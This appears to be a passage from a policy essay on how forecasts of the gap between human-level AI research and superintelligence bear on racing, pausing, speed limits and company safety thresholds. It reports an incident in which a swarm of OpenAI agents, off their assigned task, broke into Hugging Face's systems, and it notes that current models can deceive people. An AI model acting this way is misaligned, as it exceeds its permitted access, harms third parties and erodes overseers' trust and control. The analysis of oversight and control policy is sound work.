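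These trials should show whether news about AI and jobs changes people's plans, but they won't show whether the story about superintelligence does. A student who expects AI to take over office work and one who expects superintelligence by 2030 might both switch from accounting to nursing, and their university records would look the same.

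## How the story is used in policy

People who expect a short gap between human-level AI research and superintelligence draw conflicting conclusions from it. Some want their country to build superintelligence first, some want everyone to slow down, and others want governments to write laws and build institutions before the gap begins. Each conclusion depends on further premises, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

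| Policy | Why a short gap would call for it | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Race to be first | A lead of a few months could become a decisive advantage | The winner can control its AI and use it before rivals catch up, and rivals won't agree to slow down |
| Pause or slow down | People would have no time to notice and correct mistakes | The mistakes would be hard to undo, rivals would slow down too, and developers would use the extra time well |
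| Prepare in advance | Laws and institutions take longer to create than the gap lasts | People can design useful rules before they see the AI, and can't leave the job to the AI itself |

### Racing to be first

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to arrive perhaps a year after human-level AI. He used the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition quickly defeated a large Iraqi army whose equipment was a few decades behind, to show the military value of a technological lead. He argued that if superintelligence does decades of military research in a few years, a country that gets it a year or two before its rivals could have a similar advantage. He wanted the US government to take charge of a national AI project by about 2027 or 2028, and AI companies to start protecting their secrets from Chinese spies immediately.

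The value of a lead in AI depends heavily on how long superintelligence takes to follow human-level AI. Suppose an American company reaches human-level AI research six months before a Chinese one. If superintelligence takes another six months, the American company has it by the time its rival reaches human level. If it takes ten years of steady progress, the American company is only 5% of the way there by then.

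But a six-month lead is worth much less if the rival can steal the finished model, or if new weapons take years to build. It could be worth nothing if the winner can't control its AI. Aschenbrenner recognized this last problem and wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could then slow down and use part of its lead to work on safety.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI and data centre companies, and top priority for the program in defence supply chains. The Commission defined AGI as AI that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. That is already close to superintelligence, so the recommendation didn't depend on how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The Commission did assume that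 China was in the race, and the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that it had given almost no evidence that China's government was racing to build AGI.

### Slowing down

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. This position doesn't depend on a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Someone who expects the gap to last thirty years could sign the statement. A short gap would only make the ban more urgent, because governments would have less time to agree on one after AI had started doing AI research.

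The letter "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies and published in July 2026, relies more directly on the feedback loop. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its warning that the companies think they could be close to automating AI research. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

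Calls for a slowdown have gone to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Expecting a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence makes a slowdown look urgent, but it also makes companies less likely to slow down voluntarily. A company that stops for three months can catch up later if the gap is ten years, but could lose the race if the gap is six months.

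In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026). He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assigned task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

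He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet deceive people or act coherently, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study. Today's models can do both, and he believed an extra year or two of research on them would greatly reduce the danger. This argument addresses the premise that developers would use the time well, but it depends on lessons from today's models still applying to much more powerful ones.

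Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right".

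In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that competition is pushing companies towards dangerous choices but objects to letting them set their own pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A limit agreed among the leading companies could protect their position. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing the companies of coordinating to "pace" AI, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

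### What a speed limit would do

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His position therefore draws on both the case for racing and the case for slowing down.

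The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company has also postponed the main training of its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, and has given six METR researchers access similar to its employees'.

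If getting from human-level AI research to superintelligence takes ten generations of models, each helping to build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation would add 20 to 30 months. A gap of a few months would become one of two years or more. Anthropic's 14-day waits would add less than five months. The rule matters most when each generation can build the next quickly. A two-month wait would barely affect a company that trains two frontier models a year, but it would drastically slow one whose models could design their successors within a week.

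The proposed waits would limit how often a new generation of AI could arrive, but not how much each one improves on the last. Researchers could presumably keep using the previous model while they waited, so each generation might be a large step, and superintelligence might take three generations instead of ten. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the waits "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

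Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubted that regulators could judge models case by case, since nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might later do. They warned that dangerous work could continue with official approval. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked most of the proposals but not Anthropic's record. He said its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

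Even the evaluators may see less than Amodei promised. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies are not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also kept releasing new models for a time after it began calling for pacing. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that at the end of that month Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

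### Preparing before the gap begins

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the fullest case for preparing in advance. It begins with a thought experiment in which all the discoveries from 1925 to 2025 happen within ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

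MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would speed up technology much more than it would speed up parliaments, elections or people's thinking. A country could face new weapons, attempts to seize power and disputes over the rights of digital minds, all within a few years. They want governments to start now on writing laws against concentrated power, developing AI tools that help officials make decisions, and removing rules that would stop agencies from using advanced AI.

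MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers would solve some of these problems better than people can today, but note that others will arrive before the advisers do. An agreement to share power is also much easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. This is a strong argument for making such agreements now, but a weaker one for writing detailed technical rules, which AI may soon make obsolete.

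Anthropic's own proposals show how quickly such rules can go out of date. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Anthropic's accompanying plan would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants to review these limits every year because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time.

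In September 2026, a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others also argued for preparing. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so the call came from insiders as well as outside critics.

In a RAND report that treats AGI forecasts as scenarios to plan for, Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which events would make a government change its plans. One example is AI automating more than half of AI research. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads keeps rising linearly, it will pass half in about February 2027. But Anthropic rates that share itself, so a government would need its own way to measure automation before relying on such a trigger.

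Policy arguments about powerful AI don't always depend on how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In June 2025, Amodei argued against a Republican plan to ban state AI laws for ten years, because AI could fundamentally change the world within two. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes him as saying that "in 10 years, all bets are off". His argument depends only on when powerful AI arrives, and would be just as strong if superintelligence came decades later. The Senate voted 99 to 1 the following month to drop the proposed ban, though many senators had other reasons, such as protecting their states' powers.

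### Whether the story moved officials

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, which is the clearest evidence that it reached the top of the US government. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *AI 2027* describes a race that ends badly, and Vance took the danger seriously but also saw it as a reason to keep racing.

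Other officials cited the story's apparent failures. In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the warnings of a rapid takeoff were wrong because leading models were improving at similar rates and none had pulled far ahead. But nobody had automated AI research yet, so the takeoff he was describing hadn't had a chance to begin. When Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI to around 2030, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan complained that the scenario *AI 2027* needed a new name, or at least a correction more prominent than a footnote. His complaint about the title was fair, but it concerned when AGI would arrive and was not evidence about how soon superintelligence would follow.

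In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project, as the Commission had done with its own proposal. The mission uses AI to speed up scientific research and isn't a program to build AGI. The shared comparison suggests that the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI had spread in Washington, but it doesn't show that the Commission inspired the order.

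At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump said, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also wanted official documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. He signed an order to that effect on 29 September. The US government's term "super intelligence" now covers today's chatbots, so it no longer distinguishes human-level AI from superintelligence, and official statements about superintelligence are harder to interpret.

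On the same day, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no government auditor and no common testing method. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own. But the dangers listed in it are hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining access to systems they shouldn't, and Crowell & Moring link an earlier order on testing models to cybersecurity. The accord therefore looks more like a response to the summer's incidents than to a belief that superintelligence will follow quickly.

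Trump's September meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for further talks. The Americans called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei had proposed coordination with China two weeks earlier, but there is no public evidence that his essay led to the talks. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times had dismissed his call for pacing as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

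The story's influence is much easier to document in Congress. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. It would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans, according to the sponsors' press release, carried by the Orlando Advocate in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

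The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across *most* domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Even AI only slightly better than people in most fields would count. The ban could therefore apply as soon as AI reaches human level, or earlier if AI overtakes people in most other fields before it can do research alone. This avoids having to recognize superintelligence at the last moment, but it would also outlaw systems that someone expecting a long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would want to use for decades. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills.

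### Thresholds inside the companies

Some AI companies have written the feedback loop into their own safety rules. Anthropic's test is whether AI has roughly doubled the company's pace of progress. OpenAI set a higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. AI reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep that up for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

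METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has increased by a factor of about 1.9. If the whole acceleration counts, that is just below the company's own threshold of two. If only AI's share counts, and METR's guess of 80% is right, the figure is about 1.7. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side of the threshold. Even experts with access to the company's private data can't tell 1.7 from 2.3, which makes the threshold hard to apply.

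Crossing the threshold would also have limited consequences. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to unilaterally stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the delayed training less than four weeks after METR's report, but he presented them as first steps towards the law he wants, not as something the threshold required.

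OpenAI's fivefold test has a different weakness, which is that its warning could come late. Suppose the company waits four months to make sure the speed-up is lasting. At five times the 2024 pace, it makes 20 months of progress in that time. Davidson and Houlden very roughly put the distance from human-level AI research to superintelligence at ten years of progress, so OpenAI would have covered a sixth of it before the test was met. The alternative criterion, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but someone would have to decide when an AI qualifies.

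### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of the future behind all three policies. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguished inventing a method from turning it into products and getting people to use those products well. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganized their workers around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

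Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished intelligence from power. A very capable system can do great harm only if it gets access to money, machines or weapons, and people can control that access. They therefore preferred resilience to keeping AI in a few hands. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, but restricting the best models fails as soon as one leaks. They feared that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

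Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on hospitals and courts adopting AI. An AI company can use a new model for research the day training finishes. METR's findings support this reply, since Anthropic's pace doubled while AI's effect on the wider economy was still small. Slow adoption is good evidence that most workplaces wouldn't be transformed immediately even if the gap were short, but it is little help in estimating how long the gap will be.

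The attack on Hugging Face challenges the idea that people can simply control what AI has access to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems even though the company had not chosen to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this shows the need for better security everywhere, which they recommend. Better security works against an attacker whose methods are known, but less well against one that discovers new methods faster than defenders can respond.

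Although their forecasts differ by decades, both sides published a joint essay in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that superintelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that AI shouldn't control critical infrastructure, and that transparency and outside audits are useful. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

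### One year or twenty

If a government doesn't know how long the gap before superintelligence will last, it can ask which measures would be worth having whether the gap is short or long. The table assumes that the gap starts with human-level AI research.

| Measure | If the gap is one year | If the gap is twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports on how much AI speeds up AI research | Give the government most of its warning | Cost little and show that there is time |
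| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Help only if they are there before the gap starts | Catch ordinary safety failures too |
| Protecting models from theft | Keeps the most dangerous systems away from criminals and rivals | Still worthwhile, though rivals can build their own |
| Fixing software flaws and watching for new diseases | Has to be mostly finished beforehand | Useful throughout |
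| A 60–90-day wait before a new model does AI research | Could make the gap much longer | Slightly delays each model's contribution |
| A Manhattan-style program | Has to start years earlier and could speed up the race | Costs a great deal for a lead that rivals can erase |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Could prevent a disaster if other countries join | Has to hold for decades and gives up many benefits |

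The case for the first four rows is strongest, because they would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. But reporting has to be frequent. Under Anthropic's June plan, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, so the government could count on only two reports during a one-year gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whom Trump appointed in October, has 120 days, a third of that gap, to write its first report on AI's risks and opportunities.

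The waiting period also works fairly well whether the gap is long or short. If the gap turns out to be twenty years, companies will have lost a few months of help from each new model, and Congress can shorten the wait. Without such a rule already in place, Congress may not have time to pass one if the gap is only one year. The rule would still need to cover foreign companies somehow, or American companies would lose time to rivals that don't wait.

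A race program depends much more on the forecast. The original Manhattan Project took about three years, from 1942 to 1945, so a government that waited for human-level AI research before starting a similar project would finish too late if superintelligence followed within a year. To finish in time, it would have to start while the arrival date of human-level AI research and the gap before superintelligence were both still guesses. China would probably respond long before anyone knew whether those guesses were right.

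The Future of Life Institute asks for a ban on superintelligence that can be lifted if certain conditions are met, which is less risky than a permanent ban. If the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is long, researchers have many years to agree on whether superintelligence can be safe. If it is short, the ban has to be in force before human-level AI arrives, and someone outside the companies has to be able to tell when a system is close to superintelligence.
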